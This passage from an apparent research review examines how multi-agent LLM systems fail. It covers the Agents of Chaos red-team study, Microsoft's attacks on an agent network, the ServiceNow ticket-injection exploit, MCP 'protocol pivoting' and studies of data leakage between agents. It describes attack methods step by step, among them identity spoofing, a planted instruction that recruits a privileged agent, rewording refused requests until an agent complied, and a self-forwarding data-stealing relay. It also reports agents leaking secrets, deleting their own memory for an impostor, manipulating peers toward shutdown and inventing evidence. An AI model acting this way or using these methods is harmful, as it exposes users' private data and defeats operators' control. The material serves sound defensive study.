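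Their most striking figures concern error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised, with a single agent set at 1. It would be easy to conclude that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, but the figure estimates how much extra computation coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the researchers put amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates were also close, except for independent teams:

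| Structure | Error amplification (extra computation) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification figure did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The stronger evidence for an orchestrator that checks its sub-agents is therefore the kinds of error it catches. Agents left out information they needed at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, but numerical errors, such as those from rounding or converting units, fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. That is a weakness in a system that pays refunds, because a wrong amount can look as plausible as the right one.

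The benefit also depended on the task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at the same time, but 50% worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports experiments with seemingly opposite results. Errors quickly spread throughout teams built around a central agent, but built up more slowly in decentralised ones. A likely explanation is that a central agent can stop errors if it cross-checks reports, but quickly spreads them to the whole team if it merely forwards those reports.

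*From Spark to Fire* also gives a condition for errors to grow at first, βρ(A) > δ, where β is how strongly an error passes along one connection, δ is the share of errors that agents correct in each round, and ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent has k contacts, ρ(A) is k. With four contacts and β at 0.1, errors grow unless agents correct at least 40% of them per round. The earlier pk calculation counted each agent's contacts once, but here an uncorrected error can spread again in every round, so even weak transmission is enough for errors to grow if agents correct none of them.

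Further evidence favours a hierarchy with active checking. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) deliberately introduced mistakes into some agents' work across six multi-agent systems and four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that could talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two structures without this hierarchy. The researchers then let agents challenge each other's outputs and added an inspector to review and correct messages. At best, the teams recovered from 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

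### Notes that cross from one user to another

Information can also be right for one person and wrong for another. For example, if the retailer pooled its agents' notes, an agent might read that one trade customer need not return broken goods and stop requiring returns from everyone.

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that share memory between several users. In one of their examples, a hospital worker asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that she means the past twelve months. The agent stores her question and the answer. When a colleague later asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition and reports two patients instead of none.

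The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each with up to three related tasks from other users and ran every pair three times with GPT-4o. Two sets of tests used an agent that writes database queries about hospital patients and keeps past questions and code for reuse. A third set used an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace that could see everyone's earlier conversations.

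The conventions changed the later results in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57% on Slack. Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors if misapplied and kept only later tasks that the agent had completed correctly without them. The figures therefore measure how often an agent errs when such a convention is present, not how often these errors occur in ordinary use.

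The errors took three forms:

- **Changed meanings.** One Slack user agreed that the general channel was only for official announcements. When another user asked for a survey to go to the channel with the most members, the agent posted it elsewhere and halved its audience.
- **Changed calculations.** The agent rounded costs to whole numbers because an earlier user had wanted them that way.
- **Changed procedures.** One user accepted a message count that left out messages with links. The agent later left them out of another user's ranking too.

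Many of these failures gave no warning. On one hospital database, 98% of the failed runs produced a wrong answer and 2% produced no answer. On the other, which had a more complicated structure, 41% produced no answer, often because the altered code did not run. No answer is safer here than a wrong one, because a user who gets a plausible number has little reason to question it.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove personal conventions from each interaction before storing it. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases, because the cleaning removed descriptions of conventions but left the conventions themselves in the stored code. A better cleaner might find a rounding rule, which occupies one identifiable place in the code, but deleting a single line would not remove a procedure that shapes the whole program.

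Labels alone do not solve the problem either. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could see several users' preferences, each marked with its owner's name. The agents had instructions to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative and the others as weak hints at most. Some still acted on another user's preferences, such as naming rules for code, hot drinks or business-class flights. Lee and Tiwari found that sender labels alone gave similarly little protection against planted instructions.

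### Which errors separation can stop

Separating users' memories works better than labelling them because an agent cannot misapply a note it never receives. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments called MemLeak, in which searches of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. The researchers could block this by splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each search result. Software can enforce all three without relying on a model to judge whether a note is relevant.

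Separation also blocks useful sharing. A hospital, for example, may want its agent to reuse a good database query for all staff. Yang and colleagues suggest recording which user, task and scope each stored item belongs to, and checking the item again before applying it to anyone else. *Always-On Agents* argues that writing something to shared memory should never silently widen its scope. The retailer could then share a note about how its courier labels parcels while keeping a customer's special terms in that customer's record.

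Separation can also keep out stray context, such as the stranger's address in the orders agent's report. But no rule about who may read or write the channel would block the false delivery status, because the orders agent is supposed to report deliveries to the orchestrator, and the report belongs to the right customer's case. For the same reason, an orchestrator may not detect when a sub-agent substitutes different data for what it was asked to find.

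Stricter separation could even make this error harder to catch. Comparing the customer's order number with the one the orders agent looked up requires passing both numbers along with the case. If the reply agent passes on only a complaint type and the orders agent returns only a delivery status, there are no order numbers to compare. A similar check could reject an outdated delivery status, but only if the orders agent includes the time of the lookup.

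## What has happened where agents and outsiders shared channels?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of attack at a time. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers worked less systematically, spending two weeks talking to six agents and looking for ways to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and control of their own machines. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases, most of them failures, and five further attempts that the agents largely resisted.

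### Six agents and twenty visitors

The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that Zhang and colleagues attacked with self-copying text. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an owner, who configured the agent and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. All six could run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

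They communicated mainly through Discord, a chat service with group channels and private ones:

| Channel | Could non-owners read it? | Could non-owners write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Discord channel | Yes, if they were on the server | Yes |
| Private Discord channel | Only the person in it | Only the person in it |
| Email | Only the correspondents | Yes |
| The agent's own files | Not directly, but the agent could show them | Not directly, but the agent could edit them on request |

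Everything except the files was therefore a public channel. The channels had different readers, and the agents themselves had to keep track of who could read each one.

### Agents that lost track of their audience

Natalie Shapira, a non-owner, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed and said it would reply "silently via email only", but it posted the reply in a public Discord channel, where everyone could see that a secret existed, though not the password itself.

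Shapira then asked Ash to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, and she approved this twice. The reset cut Ash off from its mailbox, and Ash reported that the secret was gone. But its owner could still read the email on the provider's website. When the owner later asked for a summary of the day to post, Ash described the episode on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

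Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents did not reliably track which channels were visible to whom, and so could not tailor what they disclosed to the audience. They distinguish this failure from a lack of privacy inside the model. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and an owner can hide that reasoning from the chat. Hiding it achieves little if the agent then puts the same information in a file, a summary of a tool's output or the wrong channel.

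Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw gave the agents no designated private workspace, a problem engineers could fix. They suspect that even after that fix, agents might still fail to realise that outsiders can see a given workspace.

Discord already stores who belongs to each channel, so software could apply a fixed rule that stops an agent from posting an email reply to a group. That rule would have blocked Ash's first mistake, but not the Moltbook post. Ash wrote that post afresh at its owner's request, so blocking it would have required recognising that the new text revealed a secret.

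In other leaks, the agent replied to the person it meant to address, but he had no right to the information. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number in one of its owner's emails. When he asked for the full email instead, Jarvis gave him the number along with bank and medical details. Ash gave the same man a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

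Agents could also lose track of who had written a message. A researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux received its own earlier messages, tagged with its user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

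An agent can mistake its own message in a chat log for someone else's because, unlike a person, it doesn't remember writing the message and has only the surrounding text to go by. Designers can reduce this risk by having software mark or remove an agent's own messages before the agent reads the channel.

Operators can also misjudge which channels are open to their agents. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages during a security evaluation in July.

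### A forged identity in a fresh channel

A non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and told him to ask its owner, Chris. The non-owner then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused.

The same trick worked when he opened a new private channel. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted him as Chris based on his name and tone. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of past interactions. He also changed its name and gave himself administrative access.

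Separating the channels made this attack easier. Ash had already identified the man as an impostor in one channel, but that knowledge did not carry over to others. A system that separates its channels therefore needs a way to pass security warnings between them, even if it shares little else.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel. This helps on Discord but is harder for agents that also use services without a stable ID. It also relies on the agent to check. Payment or administration software that verified the ID itself would be safer, for the same reason the retailer's payment software should look up prices itself.

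A forged identity in a private channel can also have public effects. After the two weeks ended, Shapira used the same method to pose as Chris, told Ash that a named person was trying to harm him, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and others, and within minutes people were asking Shapira about the message. Ash would also have posted the claim on Moltbook, but its account was temporarily suspended.

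### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

Another researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution", a set of rules for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it.

He later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one, a "security test day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it sent Flux manipulative emails. He also added a table of banned members, and when he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira.

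A check that looks only at what an agent stores misses this method, because the memory file contained the same harmless-looking link before and after the researcher changed the rules. Zha and Wang's proposal to label stored text from outside sources would work here only if the software also labelled whatever the agent fetched through the link.

Ash refused to follow the holidays about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instruction, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Refusing half the time gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of five refusals in a row would be only about 3%, and this researcher could also use Ash's refusals to improve the next attempt.

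Ash also gave the link to Jarvis and explained what the constitution was for. Shapira and colleagues describe this as voluntary and unprompted, since no instruction on Discord or in the document told Ash to share it. But they write that other agents had asked about the constitution, so Ash may have been answering a question. Either way, the outsider gained a possible route to a second agent. The case study doesn't report that Jarvis acted on the rules.

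The warning against self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested probably would not have stopped Ash from sharing the constitution, because the text contained no request to pass it on. Ash shared it as a colleague might share a useful document.

Requests to spread something harmful were much less successful. In one failed attempt, a researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the text and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image, and it dismissed more than 14 attempts to claim authority through fake configuration tags. These attempts were more obviously attacks than the successful one, which looked like cooperation.

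### Two agents that trusted the same account

The agents Doug and Mira received an email from someone claiming to be their owner, Andy. The sender, who was another researcher, wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts and asked the agents to stop listening to the impostor. Both agents correctly identified the email as manipulation.

The agents' check was too weak to support their conclusion. They asked for confirmation on Discord, and Andy's account replied that he was still himself. An impostor controlling the account would have answered the same way, so the reply was no evidence either way. The agents treated it as proof and congratulated each other on having caught the trick.

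Two agents here provided no more protection than one, since both relied on the Discord account whose ownership was in doubt. Three agents voting on an answer they all looked up in one faulty record would have the same problem. A useful check would have relied on someone an account thief did not control, such as another member of the laboratory who could speak to Andy in person. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents often have no access to a trusted third party outside the platforms they use.

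The agents also rejected the photographs and answers to personal questions that the sender offered. Doug reasonably objected that the sender had chosen the tests himself, but the agents left no way for a real owner who had lost his accounts to recover access.

On another occasion, contact between the two agents did some good. Shapira had asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they discussed the requests in a shared channel, Doug warned that Shapira was making the same probing requests to both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying. However, the researchers found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so the lesson may have been lost when the conversation ended. Ash's link to the constitution, by contrast, was saved in its memory.

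### How far the laboratory study can be trusted

According to OpenClaw's own security recommendations, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues ignored these recommendations. They gave twenty people direct access and lifted restrictions that OpenClaw places on tools by default.

The study arguably confirmed what OpenClaw's documentation already warned about, but the results are still relevant to real use because people do run these agents with weak protection. Zhang and colleagues found no publicly available configuration that had enabled the controls needed to stop their attack from spreading.

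The study's larger gap on the question of separating channels is that it did not test a second set of agents with non-owners kept off Discord. That rule would have prevented several of these attacks in the form they took, but attackers might have carried out some of them by email instead.

The study also gives no failure rates, and its method could not have produced any. The researchers kept trying until they found a failure, since one example is enough to prove a weakness exists, and they did not document every failed attempt. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

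Although there were six agents, the evidence is narrow because the cases of the secret, the forged identity and the constitution all involved one agent, Ash, running on one model. Doug and Mira ran on a different model but also had a different owner and server, so the cases where they did better are not a fair comparison of the models. People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents seldom used the features that let them work unprompted, and they often asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

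### A network of more than 100 agents

A larger test has similar limits but covers more kinds of interaction. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal company platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a human user. The agents ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class and became active every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, trade goods and pay each other. Many had weeks of history and established reputations.

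Anyone with an agent on such a platform can send direct messages, so for any one user's agent they are public channels, even though they look private. Three of the four attacks used direct messages.

The attacker sent one agent instructions, presented as a relay game, to fetch its user's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

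Each agent had one contact and always passed the message on, so pk in the earlier arithmetic was 1 and the message neither multiplied nor died out. Besides leaking data, it used more than 100 model calls that the victims' users had to pay for.

An attacker obtained sensitive details about a user from that user's agent, called Bob in the write-up, without contacting Bob. She told a second agent, Charlie, that it was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's set-up and report back. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, Bob revealed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie passed these on to the attacker.

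Charlie had not copied the attacker's wording, so a filter looking for it in Bob's messages would have found nothing. The retailer's reply agent similarly turned a customer's false memo into an ordinary internal report. Microsoft Research notes that an operator can recognise this pattern only by following messages across the network, since no single agent sees the whole route.

The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it, so any agent that tried to check the story ended up asking the attacker.

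Many agents complied. One named five of the agents it had exchanged messages with and summarised each conversation. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, which turned a stranger's message into a standing instruction. Others refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". Like Doug and Mira, the agents that complied had looked for confirmation, but it didn't protect them because they looked in the wrong place.

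In the fourth attack, the attacker manipulated one well-regarded agent into posting on the public forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, but the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them, so the total somewhat overstates how widely the rumour caught on. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

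The forum also helped agents defend themselves. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto in response to the discussion the attacks had prompted, and it became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had previously worked. Shutting down the forum would have stopped both the rumour and the manifesto. Microsoft Research believes the manifesto improved resistance, which is plausible, but the researchers had no similar network without the manifesto for comparison.

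The write-up gives detailed counts for individual attacks but no overall success rates or comparison of the models. The worm's 100% success rate is based on six agents. The Microsoft result shows that a network of agents with access to private data can spread a malicious message without further help from the attacker, but it doesn't show that such messages usually travel far. On Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that almost no attempts spread from one agent to another.

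### A low-level user and a powerful agent at ServiceNow

Commercial products have similar weaknesses. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and ask for help with tasks they cannot complete alone. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that an attacker could use this feature against its users. Aaron Costello, who then led research at the security company AppOmni, found the weakness and demonstrated it on a test system.

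Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat that only an administrator could use. One could read and categorise support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but could not read other people's. The attack ran as follows:

1. The ordinary user submitted a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it could not do so alone.
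2. The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The agent read the description and recruited the second agent, which had the tools to do what it asked.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

The agents acted with the administrator's permissions because, by default, they take on the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. David C recommends instead that an agent's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes.

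The attacker could not open the administrator's chat, but he could write to a ticket that an agent in that chat would read. He then got the data out through the same ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data to an outside address.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The underlying model supported agent discovery, agents deployed to the same chat automatically joined one team, and newly published agents were automatically visible to the rest of their team. The recruitment also required that the agents' tools could act without a person approving each step. Costello told The Hacker News that the recruitment "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

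ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni does not mention any change to the defaults, so customers who want protection have to change the settings themselves. Costello recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and putting agents into separate teams, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot recruit one that can change records. He acknowledges that separate teams limit the damage but do not rule out an attack.

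AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem, because in the same month it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for prompt injection (AppOmni, 2025). But the attack is specific enough for others to test, and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour it relies on.

### Instructions relayed through tool protocols

Agents from different suppliers increasingly connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024. In 2026, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. The French developer site Developpez reports in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* that all six organizations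 acknowledged vulnerabilities related to MCP.

Attackers plant an instruction in material handled by a minor agent, such as one that translates text or analyses data. These agents often have weak filters or none. The agent passes the instruction on as a normal task, and the next agent carries it out because the request came from another agent in the system, though it might have refused the same request from an outsider.

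In some cases the last step is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. The most serious flaw of this kind, with a severity score of 8 out of 10, was in a Google tool that connects agents to databases. According to Infobae, an attacker could manipulate a parameter to make the tool contact an internal service. The tool followed redirects without properly checking where they led.

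Google fixed it by restricting which network addresses the tool may contact. Rapid7 fixed a much less serious flaw, rated 2.7 out of 10, in September. The press reports describe no fixes at the other four organisations.

Mohiuddin calls his technique "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one communication system and exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that this is essentially a form of prompt injection, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

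Vervier's objection is fair for the first half of the attack, in which an agent reads planted text and passes it on, as agents did in Lee and Tiwari's experiments two years earlier. But the Google case also required a conventional software flaw, which Google could fix without making any model better at recognising planted instructions. Engineers could overlook that fixable flaw if the whole attack is called prompt injection, though calling it something new could wrongly suggest that the first half needs a new explanation.

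Costello and Mohiuddin both proved that an attack was possible. Neither AppOmni's account nor the press reports on Mohiuddin's work describe criminals using these weaknesses against a real victim. A severity score rates how bad a flaw could be, not how often anyone exploits it, so it isn't evidence of such attacks.

SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* notes that the best-known examples of indirect prompt injection in general are also still research demonstrations, though attackers are clearly experimenting. It cites an April 2026 Google study that searched a large archive of public web pages and found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure counts instructions planted on web pages, which do harm only if an agent with suitable tools reads and follows them.

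## Does keeping messages internal protect the data in them?

A private channel stops outsiders from reading messages directly, but it does not limit what the agents tell each other. Suppose someone who is expecting a gift asks the retailer when it will arrive. The reply agent needs only a delivery date, but the orders agent sends it the whole order, including the buyer's home address, phone number and payment details. The reply agent answers "Thursday", and checking that answer would not reveal that the orders agent shared more than it needed to.

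However, the reply agent reads strangers' messages, and the buyer's details are now in its context. If the next message contains a planted instruction, the agent may reveal them. A hijacked agent can expose more when it holds more data. If the orders agent had sent only the date, the same attack would have gained nothing.

Unlike when Ash posted in the wrong channel, every message here goes where it should but contains too much data. The remedy is data minimisation, which means giving each agent only the data it needs for its part of the task. European data protection law requires organisations to follow the same principle.

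### How much agents share

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how well agents follow this principle in 1,000 scenarios they wrote for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 sensitive fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, three of which the task required. Two specialists rated how necessary each field was, and the researchers allowed a field only if both considered it at least probably necessary.

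Five models attempted each scenario, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. This produced 4,979 usable traces, each recording both attempts. The researchers distinguished seven channels through which data could leak, and measured three of them in every trace:

| Channel | Runs with unnecessary sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% (43.2% with a single agent) |
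| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Inputs to tools | 62–86%, depending on the model (100 scenarios each) |
| Logs | Higher than for tool inputs, in the same smaller sample |
| Outputs from tools | Not measured at scale |
| Files and other stored products | Not measured at scale |

Across the first three channels combined, 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked data. The teams therefore exposed less data in their answers than single agents did, but more overall. Part of the overall increase is unavoidable because a single agent has no other agent to leak data to. El Yagoubi and colleagues also acknowledge that the coordinator received a more structured task, which may partly explain the improvement in the answers.

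In 41.7% of traces, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. The researchers describe this figure as the share of violations that a check of final outputs would miss, but it is a share of all traces. Such a check would have missed about 60% of the traces that leaked.

Messages between agents leaked data about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%). All five models leaked more in internal messages than in final outputs, and a model's leak rate in outputs is evidently a poor guide to its rate in messages. GPT-4o leaked in 17.2% of its final outputs and 76.8% of its internal messages, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked the least of the five, did so in 3.3% and 28.1%.

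The researchers combined three ways of detecting leaks. First, they planted unique marker strings, called canaries, among the sensitive data. A canary found in a message must have come from the protected data, so this method gives almost no false alarms. Second, they used software to search for recognisable formats, such as card numbers with valid check digits. Third, they used a language model to check whether a passage revealed a protected fact in other words, such as saying that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code.

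On 1,000 labelled passages, the markers alone found 8% of leaks, markers and formats together found 18%, and all three methods found 93%. An operator who searches internal messages only for exact strings would therefore miss most leaks. The full method also produced few false positives. An expert who reviewed 100 of the leaks it flagged agreed that 94 were real.

### What counts as a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues count any sharing beyond what the task needs as leakage, even when only the system's own agents see the data. These figures therefore do not mean that outsiders obtained data in 69% of runs. The researchers distinguish leakage from a breach, in which an unauthorised party receives the data, for instance by hijacking the receiving agent or reading its logs. The relays and live tests described earlier show that hijacking is a realistic risk, but the leakage rate does not measure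 how often it happens.

The rate may also include some legitimate sharing. The paper's formal definition of a leak exempts fields that a task needs, but its list of terms describes all protected data as off limits for internal sharing. If the researchers applied the second rule, a coordinator that passed on a patient's name to book her appointment would have counted as leaking.

A smaller test, on four common frameworks (the software that connects agents), found leaks in only 28–35% of runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but that test's attack-free runs leaked just as often as the rest, so the difference must come from other features of the set-up. All five models are at least a year and a half old, and every team had one coordinator and one worker. The study is good evidence that agents commonly overshare, but its percentages may not apply to current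 systems.

In tests, filtering the final output did not protect internal channels. Across a set of scenarios chosen to test defences, the filter cut leakage in final outputs from 48% to 1%, but internal leakage stayed at 31%. Telling the agents to respect privacy cut leakage in final outputs to 19%, but internal leakage only to 29%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for the internal channels. It intercepts every message between agents and every entry in shared memory, and masks any sensitive field that the scenario does not allow in that channel. Over 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, an agent needed the masked data. In a separate test where agents could not share any sensitive data, they completed only 35–65% of tasks.

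The filter had an advantage because specialists had already listed the fields each task needed. An operator would have to write and update those lists itself.

### Who receives the data in a larger team

Several studies have examined whether a team's structure can limit how far data travels. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a private document and had another try to extract its contents by asking for details as if their shared task required them. The teams had four to six agents in six arrangements, and each conversation lasted up to ten rounds.

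With six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 25% of the private details when every agent could talk to every other, and 13% when the agents formed a chain. The attacker's position mattered more than the arrangement. When the document was at one end of the chain, an attacker next to it recovered 22% of the details and an attacker at the far end recovered 1%. With GPT-4o, the attacker recovered about 5% or less in every arrangement, so the arrangement made little practical difference. Most leaks occurred in the first two or three rounds, which suggests that shortening conversations would not help much.

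Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied what happens mainly through ordinary cooperation. They took 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios and ran them with larger teams. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure hardly changed, staying between 61% and 63%. But the data reached more agents. These are the results without an attacker, for agents running Qwen3-32B on the framework LangGraph:

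| Team | Scenarios in which data reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0% (no added agents) |
| Seven: a coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four, all connected | 45.6% |
| Seven, all connected | 44.1% |
| Ten, all connected | 44.7% |
| Seven, in a two-level hierarchy | 49.9% |

The rise from zero is partly due to how the researchers defined a violation. They did not authorise the added agents to see anything, so any sensitive data that reached one counted as a violation. The comparison between the larger teams is more informative, and it does not support the idea that adding agents always increases exposure.

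The hierarchy did worst, which also seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' recommendation of hierarchies. But when Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test on another framework, AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate halved to 24.7%, well below the 37.5% they found in fully connected teams.

The likely reason is how the frameworks move information. In AutoGen, agents pass data along by repeating it in messages, and each agent may leave something out. In hierarchy runs, data reached an added agent 34% of the time when the agent holding it could message an added agent directly, but only 3% of the time when it had to go through an intermediary. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, and there the intermediary made little difference (56% and 60%). Placing an intermediary between agents therefore protects data only if they have no shared store. For example, the retailer would gain little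 from routing every message through its orchestrator if all four agents can read the same customer record.

Team structure is also a weak predictor of leakage compared with the choice of model and framework. In the larger LangGraph teams, data reached an added agent in 57–66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini but only 9–12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a separate comparison of eight frameworks running the same model, leakage ranged from 0.3% with Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% with AutoGen.

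Whether agents disclose protected data also depends on what other agents ask them. In scripted conversations, agents disclosed the protected value in 26% of turns where another agent asked them to confirm a specific guess, compared with less than 3% of other turns. A hijacked agent could exploit this by asking other agents to confirm its guesses.

### Cleaning messages for each recipient

The same fact can be necessary for one agent and excessive for another. The refunds agent may need the gift buyer's payment details, for example, while the reply agent does not. A filter that ignores who will receive a message has to remove the details for both or for neither. Ogundoyin and Ikram designed a filter called RECONS that takes the recipient into account:

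1. It detects sensitive values with pattern matching, software that recognises names and similar items, and a language model for facts expressed in ordinary prose.
2. It checks whether the recipient may see each value, and lets authorised values through unchanged.
3. It transforms the rest. It encrypts account numbers into other strings of the same format, replaces names with consistent pseudonyms and rewrites descriptive passages. If none of this works, it deletes the value.

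The researchers tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that they had not used in building it. Without a filter, unauthorised recipients could read 96.7% of the values that should have been hidden. RECONS reduced this to 29.3%, about the same as a filter that deleted every sensitive value it found (28.3%). However, RECONS kept 94.1% of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5% for the deleting filter.

The evidence for that advantage is weak because only ten of the 405 scenarios contained any data that agents were allowed to share. A simpler version that used one list of permitted fields for all recipients kept 100% of authorised disclosures and left 29.8% of the forbidden values readable, so adapting the filter to each recipient added very little in this test. The measure of authorised disclosures may also be unreliable, because the results list 0% as kept when no filter was running, although unfiltered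 messages should have kept all of them. The researchers did not test whether the agents could still complete their tasks.

Much still leaked. In 95.5% of the remaining cases, RECONS had never detected the value, so better rules about recipients would not have stopped them. It did worst with facts that have no fixed format, such as a legal strategy or a note about someone's health, and 55.7% of these remained readable.

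### Sending only what the task needs

Even a filter that removes every sensitive word can leave the secret easy to guess. Suppose an employee has chemotherapy every third Monday, and a coordinating agent wants to schedule a meeting with her. Her assistant deletes "chemotherapy" and "hospital" from its message but still says that she is away every third Monday until June, works from home for three days afterwards and is avoiding crowded rooms. A reader could easily infer the reason from these details, though the coordinator needed only a time when she could meet, such as Wednesday at two.

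Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, use a similar scheduling problem to explain Minimum-Necessary Communication, a protocol that selects a sufficient message instead of cleaning an excessive one. It works in five steps:

1. The application issues a disclosure contract. This specifies the purpose of the message, its recipient, the fields it may contain, when it expires, where it may go next (including logs) and whether anyone may store it in memory.
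2. The application generates a short list of possible messages. For the meeting, these might be the full explanation, a redacted summary, a yes or no to a proposed time, and a single suggested time.
3. A validator rejects messages that break the contract or do not give the recipient enough to do its job.
4. The protocol chooses the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk of revealing the secret.
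5. A reference monitor, which is software that checks every operation against the rules, enforces the contract on delivery and again whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the message. If an agent derives a new message from it, the new one may have tighter limits but not looser ones.

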